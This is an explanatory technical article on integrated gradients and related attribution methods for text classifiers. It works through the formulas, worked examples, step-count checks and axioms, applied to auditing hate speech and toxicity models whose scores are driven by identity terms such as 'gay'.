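# Integrated gradients for text classifiers and the auditing of hate speech models

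## What a hate speech classifier computes and what an auditor wants to know

A hate speech classifier assigns a piece of text a number, usually between 0 and 1. Websites use the number to decide whether to remove a comment, hide it or send it to a human moderator. Most of these classifiers are neural networks, and reading a network's weights does not reveal why one comment scored high and another low. Integrated gradients is a method that divides the network's output for a single text among the words of that text, so an engineer can check whether a high score came from an insult or from the word "Muslim". This check matters because, since at least 2017, researchers have found that such classifiers can give high scores to harmless sentences that name a social group.

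Much of the evidence comes from classifiers for toxicity, which covers rude or disrespectful comments in general. Hate speech is a narrower category, limited to attacks on people for a protected characteristic such as religion or race. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, warn that a tool built to measure toxicity may measure hate speech poorly, and that many studies ignore the difference. Both kinds of classifier have the problem with group names.

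### From comment to flag

One example pairs the comment "I am gay" with the toxicity classifier that Liu and Avci trained at Google in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification* (2019). The classifier is easy to follow because it is a small convolutional network, an older design than most in use now.

The program first splits the comment into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This comment has three. It then looks up each token's embedding vector, a list of numbers that represents the token in all later calculations. Liu and Avci used 128 numbers per token and padded every comment to 100 tokens, so the network's input is a table of 100 rows and 128 columns. Any method that scores a word therefore has to derive the score from the 128 numbers in that word's row.

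Filters then slide along the table, covering two, three or four neighbouring tokens at a time, and each filter gives a strong response to some pattern. The network keeps the strongest response of each filter and combines them into two raw scores, one for "toxic" and one for "not toxic". The difference between the two is the logit, z, which can be any number, positive or negative. A fixed formula turns it into a probability:

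p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 gives 0.5. Liu and Avci's network gave "I am gay" a toxicity probability of 0.915, which corresponds to a logit of about 2.38. It gave "I am straight" 0.085, or a logit of about −2.38. (That the two probabilities add up to 1 is a coincidence, since they belong to different sentences.)

In the last step, the site flags any comment that scores above a threshold chosen by a person. With a threshold of 0.5 it flags "I am gay", but with 0.95 it flags neither sentence, although the network has not changed. A score of 0.915 also does not mean that 91.5% of readers would object to the comment. Hartmann and colleagues report that scores from Perspective API, the free toxicity service run by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, track neither the severity of a comment nor the agreement of human raters. They add that researchers have picked thresholds study by study, often without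 reporting them. An auditor who looks only at flags can therefore miss a fault that is clear from the scores.

Integrated gradients builds on the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly. Suppose someone raises only one of the 128 numbers for "gay" by 0.01 and the logit goes up by 0.002. The gradient for that number is 0.002 / 0.01 = 0.2. A negative gradient means the output falls as the input rises. Software can compute the gradients for the whole table in a single backward pass through the network. Training uses the same calculation on the weights, adjusting them to reduce the error on labelled examples. To explain a prediction, one holds the weights fixed and takes gradients with respect to the input. Gradients are hard to apply to words because they describe the effect of a tiny change, and a word is either in the comment or not.

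### Trained classifiers and prompted language models

Two kinds of model now do this work. The first is the fine-tuned encoder, of which BERT is the best-known example. Developers train it on a large body of general text and then on comments that people have labelled. It computes a logit from tokens as described above, except that the middle of the network mixes information between all the tokens of the comment. The second is a language model like those behind chatbots. The developer writes a prompt containing a definition of hate speech, the comment and a question, and the model answers. The natural score is the probability of one answer, say "yes", against the other. The input includes the instructions as well as the comment, so an attribution method will spread the score over both.

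Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested both kinds of model on Civil Comments, a public collection of online comments. Fine-tuned BERT labelled between 78% and 88% of the test comments correctly, depending on whether they concerned race, gender or religion. Qwen3-4B, a small language model prompted without examples, labelled 70% to 80% correctly. These results don't show that prompting is worse in general, because BERT had labelled training data and larger language models exist. Wang and colleagues left out models that write down their reasoning before answering, because the predictions traced back mostly to the reasoning steps and much less to the comment.

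Some companies run a small trained classifier first and then a language model that reads a written policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a model that takes the policy along with the content to classify, whereas a conventional classifier has to infer the policy from labelled examples. In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant content, which a slower reasoning model then reviews. The company says a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate than the reasoning model, which also takes too much computation to run on everything. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) provides ready-made policies written as prompts. Perspective API will close on December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites falling demand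 for a standalone tool. Small trained classifiers still matter despite these changes, because if a platform moderated hate speech in the same two stages, a fault in the classifier would affect which comments the reasoning model reviewed.

### How an identity term becomes a shortcut

An identity term is a non-abusive word that names a social group, such as "gay" or "Muslim". *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard account of how such words come to raise toxicity scores. The researchers, who worked at Jigsaw, used 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. They noticed that early versions of their classifier gave very high scores to sentences like "I am a gay man".

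They traced the fault to the training data. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments and 0.5% of all comments. Roughly one comment in ten was toxic, so these figures imply that nearly six in ten of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. A network that raises the score whenever the word appears will be right more often than wrong on those training examples. Such a pattern, which predicts the label in the training data without being a valid reason for it, is called a shortcut. The imbalance varied between terms. "Queer" was five times as frequent in toxic comments as in comments overall and "homosexual" four times, while "black" was only slightly more frequent and "atheist" slightly less.

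The network could in principle have learned to tell "I am gay" from an insult that uses the same word. Dixon and colleagues argue that it had too few harmless examples to learn from. When nearly every short comment containing the word is abusive, ignoring the context adds almost nothing to the training error. In Liu and Avci's network, trained on the same Wikipedia collection, the ten tokens whose embedding vectors lay closest to that of "gay" were all swear words or insults. Liu and Avci started the vectors at random values, so this arrangement came from training.

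To test the explanation, Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles, presumably harmless, that contained the over-represented terms, and retrained the network. They trained a control version with 4,620 random passages instead. They measured how unevenly false alarms fell across identity terms by adding up how far each term's false alarm rate was from the overall rate. The total dropped from 74.13 to 52.94 with the targeted passages and rose slightly, to 77.72, with the random ones. The imbalance was therefore one cause of the uneven false alarms, and adding text without correcting the imbalance did not help. But the total fell by less than a third even with the targeted passages, so either 4,620 passages were too few or something besides word frequency also contributed.

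Comment length is one possible factor, because toxic comments in the collection tended to be short. But it cannot explain the gap between 0.915 and 0.085, since "I am gay" and "I am straight" are both three words long and differ only in the last word.

### What an auditor can ask

"Is the model biased?" is too vague to test. An auditor can ask which words moved the score of a particular comment, what the score would have been if a word had been different, or whether the model treats groups differently in general. People often treat these as the same question, but the answers may not agree.

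An attribution shows which words moved a score by giving each word a number for its share in the model's output on one text. In a linear model, each feature contributes its value times its coefficient. A neural network has no such ready-made breakdown, and different methods can divide the same score differently. When Liu and Avci applied integrated gradients to "I am gay", the method attributed most of the score to "gay".

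An auditor can test how changing a word affects the score without any theory of attribution, by editing the text and running the model again, as with "gay" and "straight". *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019) gives the example of a toxicity model that scored "I hate Justin Timberlake" at 0.90 and "I hate Rihanna" at 0.69. Wang and colleagues define a measure called individual unfairness, which is the change in the model's score when the group named in a text is swapped for another. If there are several possible replacements, they compare the original score with the average of the rest. For "I am gay", with "straight" as the only replacement, individual unfairness is 0.915 − 0.085 = 0.83. A different replacement might have given a much smaller change.

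To find out whether a model treats groups differently in general, an auditor has to compare error rates over many texts, because one pair of sentences cannot settle it. Dixon and colleagues built 77,000 test sentences, half of them toxic, by putting identity terms into templates, and compared the errors for each term. Wang and colleagues trained BERT on extra copies of comments with the group names exchanged. On comments about race, average individual unfairness fell from 3.17 to 0.50, but the disparity in false alarms between groups rose from 0.50 to 5.88. Training can therefore make a model's predictions almost insensitive to a swapped name and still make its errors more uneven across groups, since real comments about different groups differ in more than the name.

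Which of these questions an auditor can pursue depends on their access to the model. Developers who audit their own models, as Jigsaw did, have access to the network itself. Outside researchers often have only a service that accepts text and returns a result. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five such commercial moderation services, from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Jigsaw, with about five million queries. It found that the services often relied on group names such as "black", flagged too much speech that argued against hate, and let through hateful comments phrased without slurs. The study could not use integrated gradients, which requires the network's gradients. Developers and anyone working with a model with downloadable weights can use the method, but other auditors have to change words in the text and see how the score changes.

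### Judging an explanation

An attribution is a claim about the model, and it can be wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that researchers had often confused: faithfulness, which is how well an attribution reflects what the model actually uses, and plausibility, which is how well it matches the reasons people give. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be worse than none. To illustrate the danger, they describe a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that sounds sensible but does not describe how the model reached it.

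Implausible attributions are useful to an auditor when they are faithful, because they reveal faults in the model. For example, an attribution that puts most of a comment's toxicity score on the word "gay" is implausible, since no sensible person would give that word as a reason for calling the comment toxic. A method tuned to produce reasonable-looking highlights could hide such a fault. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who could recognise a faithful explanation by looking at it would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies and will fail on some inputs.

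The usual tests delete words and run the model again. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for explanations of text models, gives two formulas for such tests. Here m(x) is the probability the model assigns to its predicted class on the full text x, and r is the set of words with the highest attributions.

Comprehensiveness is how much the predicted score falls when the selected words, r, are removed: m(x) − m(x without r). Higher values are better. If "I am gay" scores 0.915 and "I am" were to score 0.115, the comprehensiveness of selecting "gay" would be 0.915 − 0.115 = 0.80.

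Rationale sufficiency, which DeYoung and colleagues call sufficiency, is how much the predicted score falls when only the rationale words are kept, m(x) − m(r). A lower value is better. If "gay" alone scored 0.885, rationale sufficiency would be 0.915 − 0.885 = 0.03.

A low comprehensiveness score suggests that the chosen words had little influence. But a text with words removed may be unlike anything in the training data, in which case the model's response is hard to interpret. DeYoung and colleagues offered their formulas as a starting point and called how to measure faithfulness an open question. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) still describes it as an open problem, because the tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results for the same explanation.

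## How integrated gradients divides a score among words

Gradient times value looks like a natural word score, since in a linear model the gradient is simply the coefficient. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, showed that this reasoning breaks down in neural networks, and they introduced integrated gradients (IG) as the repair. Their counterexample has a single input:

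f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU, a function that many networks apply at every layer, returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. So f rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 for all larger x. If x goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and only x could have caused the rise. But the curve is flat at x = 2, so the gradient there is 0, and gradient times value gives x a score of 0.

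This flattening is called saturation, and it also occurs in hate speech classifiers. The formula that turns a logit into a probability p has a slope of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a logit of 0 and about 0.0025 at a logit of 6. An auditor who took gradients of the probability would therefore see tiny scores on the comments that the classifier flags most confidently. Taking gradients of the logit avoids that flat region, but functions like f also occur inside the network.

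### The formula

IG takes the gradient at every point on a straight line that leads to the input, instead of only at the end. The line starts at the baseline, a reference input that stands for absent information. For text this could be a table of embedding vectors filled with zeros. How to choose it is a question of its own, and for now any fixed starting point will do. If x is the input, x′ the baseline and F the output, the score of input number j is

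IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xⱼ dα

The first factor, xⱼ − x′ⱼ, is the change in input number j from its baseline value to its actual value. If the two values are equal, the score is 0 whatever the gradient is. The expression x′ + α(x − x′) is a point on the line. It is the baseline at α = 0, the actual comment at α = 1, and a table in which every number is halfway between the two at α = 0.5. The fraction ∂F/∂xⱼ is the gradient for number j at that point, and the integral from 0 to 1 averages this gradient over the line. The score is therefore the change in number j times the average gradient.

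In the one-input example, the line runs through the points 2α. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the full rise in the output.

### Why the scores add up

The match between score and rise is no accident. IG satisfies completeness, which means that the scores of all the inputs sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. To prove it, let g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output a fraction α of the way along the line. Then g(0) is the output at the baseline and g(1) is the output for the comment. As α grows, all the input numbers move at once, number j at the speed xⱼ − x′ⱼ, and the chain rule adds up their effects on the output:

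g′(α) = Σⱼ (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∂F/∂xⱼ

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating a rate of change gives the total change. Therefore

F(x) − F(x′) = g(1) − g(0) = ∫₀¹ g′(α) dα = Σⱼ IGⱼ

The last step is to integrate each term of the sum separately, which gives the IG formula for each input. This works only if every part of the line counts equally. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) shows that if some parts have more weight than others, the attributions generally no longer add up to the change in score.

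*Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (2021) points out that the textbook theorem requires a function whose gradient changes continuously, whereas a ReLU network has kinks. Sundararajan and colleagues assume only that the function is continuous everywhere and differentiable almost everywhere. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) instead requires the gradient to exist at almost every point on the line itself. The difference matters because a function can be differentiable almost everywhere and still have a kink along the whole line, as min(a, b) does on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). A trained network is unlikely to have a kink exactly along the line, so this is a minor worry in practice.

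### From embedding numbers to a word score

IG first gives a score to every number in the embedding table, which for Liu and Avci's classifier makes 100 × 128 = 12,800 scores per comment. Liu and Avci add up the scores in a token's row to get the token's score. If a token had only three embedding numbers, with scores of 0.9, −0.4 and 0.1, its score would be 0.6. When the program has split a word into several tokens, one can add their scores to get the word's score. Adding in groups leaves the total unchanged, so completeness holds for words as well. Padding rows score 0 as long as the baseline contains the same padding.

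*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) writes the token score as the dot product of the embedding difference (token minus baseline) and the gradient averaged along the line. The score is positive if moving from the baseline to the word raised the output on balance, and negative if it lowered it. The numbers must keep their signs when they are added. Achara, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *XU-RS*, rank tokens by the length of the row of scores as a vector, which would be 0.99 in the three-number example, but they use the signed scores to check the total.

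### A hostile word and an identity term

An invented classifier with two inputs is small enough to work through by hand. Let h be 1 if a comment contains a certain hostile word and 0 if it doesn't, let i do the same for an identity term, and let the logit be

f(h, i) = 3h + i + 2hi

The hostile word alone adds 3 to the logit, and the identity term alone adds 1. When both are present, the logit gains a further 2, so it rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 6 for a comment containing both words, (1, 1).

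The gradient for h is 3 + 2i and the gradient for i is 1 + 2h. Both inputs equal α along the straight line, so the gradients are 3 + 2α and 1 + 2α. The average of α between 0 and 1 is one half, so IG gives the hostile word 4 and the identity term 2, which sum to 6.

Occlusion scores a word by how much the output changes when the word is removed or masked. Removing the hostile word lowers the logit from 6 to 1, so its score is 5. Removing the identity term lowers it from 6 to 3, so its score is 3. These scores sum to 8, more than the logit of 6, because removing either word eliminates the term 2hi and occlusion therefore counts it twice. The plain gradient at (1, 1) is also 5 and 3. IG counts the shared 2 once and gives half to each word. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) obtains the same even split, 0.5 and 0.5, for the bare product of two inputs.

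Occlusion correctly measures the effect of deletion: if the writer took out the identity term, the logit would fall by 3, not by IG's score of 2. IG correctly measures shares of the total, with the identity term accounting for a third of the logit, provided the two words split what they add jointly. But you can't tell from these shares how the classifier works. A classifier with the logit 4h + 2i, in which the words don't interact, would receive the same IG scores of 4 and 2. Occlusion would also give 4 and 2 for that classifier, so disagreement between the two methods is a useful hint that words interact.

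IG can split a joint effect unevenly. Suppose the output is min(x₁, x₂), the inputs are 1 and 3, and the baseline is 0. The first input is smaller all along the line from the baseline, so IG gives it the entire output of 1 and gives the second input 0, although removing either would reduce the output to 0. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, consider such results misleading because both inputs are relevant. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that another method, which averages over the possible orders of adding the inputs, gives each one half. They call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". That may be fair as mathematics, but in an audit, an IG score of 0 for an identity term does not prove that the classifier ignores the term.

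### Approximating the integral

For a real network nobody can solve the integral by hand, so software takes the gradient at m points on the line and averages. Sundararajan and colleagues put the points at 1/m, 2/m and so on up to 1:

IGⱼ ≈ (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xⱼ, with k running from 1 to m

With 4 steps in the example above, the points are 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The gradient for the hostile word at these points is 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5, which averages to 4.25. For the identity term it is 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3, which averages to 2.25. The two scores sum to 6.5 instead of the required 6, so the completeness gap, the difference between these totals, is 0.5.

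| Steps | Hostile word | Identity term | Total | Completeness gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 3.00 | 8.00 | 2.00 (33%) |
| 4 | 4.25 | 2.25 | 6.50 | 0.50 (8.3%) |
| 20 | 4.05 | 2.05 | 6.10 | 0.10 (1.7%) |
| 50 | 4.02 | 2.02 | 6.04 | 0.04 (0.7%) |
| Exact | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 | 0 |

With one step, the gradient is taken only at the comment itself, so the result is gradient times input, as *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) also notes. With more steps, the gap shrinks as 2/m. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) explains this with an approximate bound. Each step adds an error of at most about half the rate at which the integrated quantity changes, times the square of the step's length. Here that quantity is the sum of the two gradients, 4 + 4α, which changes at a rate of 4, so the m steps together give m × ½ × 4 × (1/m)² = 2/m. A network whose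 gradient changes abruptly along the line needs more steps for the same accuracy.

The position of the points also affects the scores. Right-hand points make the scores too high because each point is at the end of its step, where the gradient is highest. A single point in the middle of the line would give exactly 4 and 2, since the gradients in this example rise at a constant rate. Captum's *Integrated Gradients*, the reference page of an open-source attribution library, lists midpoints as one of several options. The default is 50 points under the Gauss–Legendre rule, which spaces and weights the points unevenly to reduce the error for smooth functions.

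The completeness gap is useful because it can be computed without the exact scores. Running the classifier once on the comment and once on the baseline gives the total that the scores should reach. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap equals the error in the numerical integral of g′. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum of the scores within 5% of the correct total, but they needed 100 to 1,000 for a translation system because its network was highly nonlinear. They advised developers to check the sum and add steps if necessary. In the two-word example, 5% of 6 is 0.3, so 7 steps would be enough.

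Language models can need similar numbers of steps. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tried nine settings between 100 and 1,500. The gap levelled off at around 500 steps for the Falcon, Llama and Mistral models, while Qwen converged more slowly and was given 1,000. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) used only 50 steps on two Phi-3 models, and *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) used 8 on models that handle both text and images. Because models vary this much, measuring the gap is more reliable than copying a step count from another study.

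A gap expressed as a percentage becomes erratic when the comment and the baseline have nearly the same output. If their logits differ by only 0.1, a harmless gap of 0.02 comes out as 20%. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) avoids this problem by reporting the absolute gap for each sample and a weighted percentage over many samples.

A small gap does not guarantee that each word's score is accurate, because errors can cancel. In the two-word example, scores of 4.5 and 1.5 would leave no gap because they sum to 6, but each would be off by 0.5. Achara and colleagues therefore recommend repeating the calculation with more points and comparing the individual scores. *GNN-VIEW* (2026) does this for a model of the Earth system by correlating the scores from m steps with those from 2m. The scores seemed to settle after 4 steps, but the gap at 4 steps still varied considerably, and the total did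 not reach 99.99% of the correct value until 64 steps.

The scores can be inaccurate even when the ranking of words has stopped changing. Achara and colleagues used a variant of IG that samples its points at random to explain a language model's uncertainty about an answer, a quantity between 0 and 1. On four synthetic questions with a baseline of zeros, taking more samples hardly changed the ranking of tokens (the median correlation was 0.984), but the sum of the scores still missed its target by a median of 0.64. An auditor who only wants to know which word ranks first might accept that error, but one who intends to write that an identity term accounts for a third of the score cannot.

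In the same experiments, one set of IG scores had almost no numerical error but explained the wrong change. Adding a test result to one of the questions lowered the model's uncertainty by 0.479. To use the question without the result as a baseline, the researchers had to line up the two texts position by position, which altered the baseline. Measured from the altered baseline, the uncertainty rose by 0.003, and the IG scores summed to that figure with a gap of about 0.00001. Running the model on the baseline before and after alignment reveals this problem without the need to compute IG scores.

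### Two words that are each enough

In the next example either of two abusive words is enough to trigger the flag. Let a and b be 1 when the comment contains [slur A] and [slur B], and let the output be

f(a, b) = min(1, a + b)

Suppose a classifier's output is a + b, capped at 1, where a and b are each 1 when a particular slur is present and 0 when it is absent. One slur brings the output to 1 and the second adds nothing. Shrikumar and colleagues use a small network with this behaviour to illustrate saturation. With both slurs present, the sum is 2, which is past the cap, so both gradients are 0. Occlusion also gives each slur 0, because removing just one leaves the output at 1. Integrated gradients (IG) follows the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and at a fraction α of the way along it the sum is 2α. Both gradients are 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so IG gives each slur 0.5, for a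 total of 1.

All three results describe the function correctly. The gradient shows that a slight change to either input would make no difference. Occlusion shows that a writer who deleted one slur would still be flagged, which a moderator advising that writer needs to know. The two zeros do not mean that neither slur matters, since deleting both takes the output to 0. IG shows that the slurs together account for the whole rise and contribute equally to it, but its 0.5 does not mean that deleting one would halve the score.

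In an audit, misreading the zeros from occlusion is more dangerous. Suppose b stands for the word "gay" instead of a slur, and the classifier has learned to flag any comment containing that word. If a comment also contains a slur, occlusion gives "gay" a score of 0, which hides the shortcut, while IG gives it 0.5. Occlusion would reveal the shortcut in a comment with no slur, such as "I am gay", so an auditor who has only occlusion should include such comments.

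This function's gradients are exactly 0 on the flat part of the line, but in a large network the output can stay nearly constant while individual gradients remain large and cancel in the sum. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) examined this in an image classifier by computing separate scores for the part of the line where the output was still rising and the part where it had levelled off. The scores from the flat part looked much noisier, and the full IG scores were more similar to these than to the scores from the rising part. Averaging along the line therefore recovers contributions that the final gradient misses, but it can also add noise. This noise doesn't show up in the completeness gap, because terms that cancel leave the total unchanged.

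*IG-Lens* (2026), which divides a model's output among its layers instead of its words, credits each step with the observed change in output across it. Steps over which the output doesn't change therefore contribute nothing, and the total is correct for any number of steps. This means the total can no longer be used to check whether there were enough steps.

A further difficulty with text is that a point halfway between a baseline and the vector for "gay" is not the vector of any word. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) questions whether gradients at such points reflect the model's behaviour on real text, and replaces the straight line with a path that stays close to actual words. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) reports severe distortions in large language models when the line starts from a vector of zeros. Occlusion avoids such points, though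 a comment with a word missing may also be unusual.

Occlusion needs one extra run of the classifier per word, so a 100-word comment takes 100 extra runs. IG needs one gradient calculation per step, regardless of the number of words, and software can process many steps together.

### The procedure

These steps use midpoints, which are usually more accurate than right-hand points for the same m. New code should return 4 and 2 for 3h + i + 2hi before anyone applies it to a classifier. Captum's setting for leaving out the factor xⱼ − x′ⱼ must stay at its default for the scores to add up. Achara and colleagues got infinite or undefined values from one calculation in a 16-bit format and used 32-bit numbers for their most precise checks.

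1. Fix the classifier's weights and switch off dropout, the random disabling of units during training. Choose the output F and the baseline x′.
2. Run the classifier on the comment and on the baseline, and record the difference F(x) − F(x′).
3. Choose a number of steps m, for example 50. For each k from 1 to m, build the table of embeddings x′ + ((k − ½)/m)(x − x′) and compute the gradient of F with respect to every number in it.
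4. Average the m gradients for each number and multiply the average by xⱼ − x′ⱼ.
5. Add up the results in each word's row or rows, keeping the signs.
6. Add up all the rows' scores, padding and special tokens included, and compare the total with the difference from step 2. If the gap exceeds 5% of that difference, double m and return to step 3. Where the difference is close to 0, use a fixed tolerance instead of a percentage.
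7. Repeat the calculation with 2m steps and compare the scores word by word. If they have changed noticeably, keep doubling. Report the final scores together with F, the baseline, m and the gap.

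## What the axioms guarantee and what they leave open

Completeness fixes the sum of the word scores but not how a method divides it among the words. A method that gave the whole change in the logit to the first word of every comment would satisfy completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore set further requirements, which they called axioms, and argued that these lead to integrated gradients (IG). They preferred axioms to experiments because deletion tests are hard to interpret. If changing the highest-scored inputs barely affects the output, the attribution may be wrong, the model may be behaving oddly, or the altered input may be unlike anything in the training data. They could not think of an experiment that would tell these causes apart.

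### The six axioms

| Axiom | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (a) | If the input and the baseline differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero score. | A comment and its baseline differ only at "gay" and have different logits, so "gay" must not score 0. |
| Sensitivity (b), or Dummy | A feature that never affects the output scores 0. | If a classifier ignores emojis, every emoji scores 0. |
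| Implementation Invariance | Two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions. | If two differently built networks compute the same function, "gay" scores the same in both. |
| Linearity | The attributions for a weighted sum of models are the weighted sum of their attributions. | A site averages an insult model and a threat model. A word that scores 2 in one and 0 in the other scores 1 in the average. |
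| Completeness | The scores sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. | The logit is 6 for the comment and 0 for the baseline, so the scores sum to 6. |
| Symmetry | Two features get equal scores if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in the input and in the baseline. | A classifier treats [slur A] and [slur B] as interchangeable and a comment contains both, so they score the same. |

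Sundararajan and colleagues treated Sensitivity (a) as a consequence of completeness, since if only one word changes, it must account for the whole difference. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions*, point out that completeness does not imply Sensitivity (a) for every method. IG satisfies both because its formula multiplies by each word's distance from the baseline, which gives unchanged words 0. The method that assigns the whole difference to the first word fails Sensitivity (a), because if "I am gay" and its baseline differ only at "gay", it still assigns the whole difference to "I".

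Implementation Invariance applies only to networks that agree on every input they can accept, including vectors that correspond to no word. Two classifiers that agree on every comment a person could type can still receive different attributions. For example, let h and i each be 1 if a certain word is present and 0 if it is absent. The outputs hi and h²i are equal for every comment, because 1² = 1 and 0² = 0, so an auditor could not tell the classifiers apart by running them on real text. But the outputs differ along the line from the baseline to the input, and IG gives the two words 1/2 each for hi and 2/3 and 1/3 for h²i.

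Symmetry rarely determines an attribution score in practice, because a text classifier's inputs are embedding values, and two of them are very unlikely to be interchangeable in a trained network. The axiom matters mainly for choosing between attribution methods.

### What other methods break

Plain gradients violate Sensitivity (a), as the flat part of 1 − ReLU(1 − x) showed. They do satisfy Implementation Invariance, because a gradient depends only on the function and not on how a network computes it.

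DeepLIFT, a method that Shrikumar and colleagues developed, avoids the flat regions by comparing the input with a baseline. So does layer-wise relevance propagation, an earlier method that passes the output score backwards from layer to layer. Roughly speaking, both replace the gradient at a point with a discrete gradient, which is the change in a layer's output divided by the change in its input. Sundararajan and colleagues show that this breaks Implementation Invariance, using two small networks:

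f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The two always have the same output. If x₁ is at least 1, the expressions inside the outer ReLU are equal, and if x₁ is smaller, both outputs are 0. For the input (3, 1) and the baseline (0, 0), the output rises from 0 to 1.

DeepLIFT's basic rule multiplies one discrete gradient per layer. In f, the outer ReLU has a discrete gradient of 1/2, because its input goes from −1 to 1 while its output goes from 0 to 1. The inner ReLU for x₁ has a discrete gradient of 1, so x₁ gets a score of 3 × 1 × 1/2 = 1.5, and x₂ gets −0.5. In g, the outer ReLU's input goes from 0 to 1, so its discrete gradient is 1. ReLU(x₁ − 1) rises by 2 while x₁ rises by 3, so x₁ gets 3 × 2/3 × 1 = 2, and x₂ gets −1. Both pairs of scores sum to 1, so the discrepancy does not show up in the completeness gap. IG gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both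 networks.

Ordinary gradients avoid this problem because they obey the chain rule. At any one point, the gradient from input to output is the product of the gradients of the intermediate steps, however the calculation is divided. Discrete gradients also multiply correctly along a single chain, because the intermediate change cancels: (Δf/Δh) × (Δh/Δx) = Δf/Δx. Sundararajan and colleagues use a formula for this single-chain case to illustrate the chain rule failing, so the inequality they print is an equality wherever it is defined. The rule fails for discrete gradients when several inputs meet in one layer, as they do in f and g. The discrete gradient of the outer ReLU then depends on the inner expression's starting value and on how much the two inputs together change it, and these differ between the two networks.

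Sundararajan and colleagues worry that training could end at either of two sets of weights that compute the same function, depending on the random starting values. The attributions would then differ for reasons unrelated to the classifier's behaviour. But two separately trained classifiers hardly ever agree exactly, so the axiom guarantees little in the more common case of two that behave almost alike.

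### Path methods and the uniqueness argument

IG follows a straight line from the baseline to the input, but other routes are possible. A path method picks a route γ(t), which starts at the baseline when t = 0 and reaches the input when t = 1, and gives input number j the score

∫₀¹ ∂F(γ(t))/∂xⱼ × γⱼ′(t) dt

Here ∂F/∂xⱼ is the gradient at the current point and γⱼ′(t) is the rate at which input j changes. On the straight line that rate is constant, and the formula reduces to IG.

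The choice of path can change the scores substantially. Suppose the logit is 3h + i + 2hi, where h stands for a hostile word and i for an identity term. A path that raises h from 0 to 1 and then does the same for i gives each word 3, because the term 2hi grows only while i is rising. The opposite order gives the hostile word 5 and the identity term 1, and the straight line gives them 4 and 2. Each pair sums to 6 because every path method satisfies Completeness. Path methods also satisfy Implementation Invariance, Linearity and Sensitivity (b).

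Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that no other methods satisfy these four axioms. They then argued that IG is the only path method that also satisfies Symmetry. The output h × i illustrates the second argument. The two words play the same role, but a path that raises h first gives i all the credit, while the straight line gives each word half.

Sundararajan and colleagues took the claim about the four axioms from economics, where Eric Friedman had proved a similar theorem about cost sharing in 2004. They gave no proof of their own because they considered attribution and cost sharing mathematically equivalent. In a cost-sharing problem, F(x) is the cost of a project when its participants demand the amounts x, and a method divides that cost among them. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published the straight-line method in 1974, and IG with a baseline of zeros uses the same formula.

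### What the cost-sharing theorem leaves out

Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the problems are not equivalent. Friedman's theorem assumes that the cost is 0 when nobody demands anything, never falls as demand grows, and has a continuous gradient, and that nobody pays a negative share. A classifier can violate all of these assumptions. Its logit at the baseline need not be 0, and the logit can fall when someone adds a word, so some words need negative scores. A ReLU network also has kinks, where its gradient jumps.

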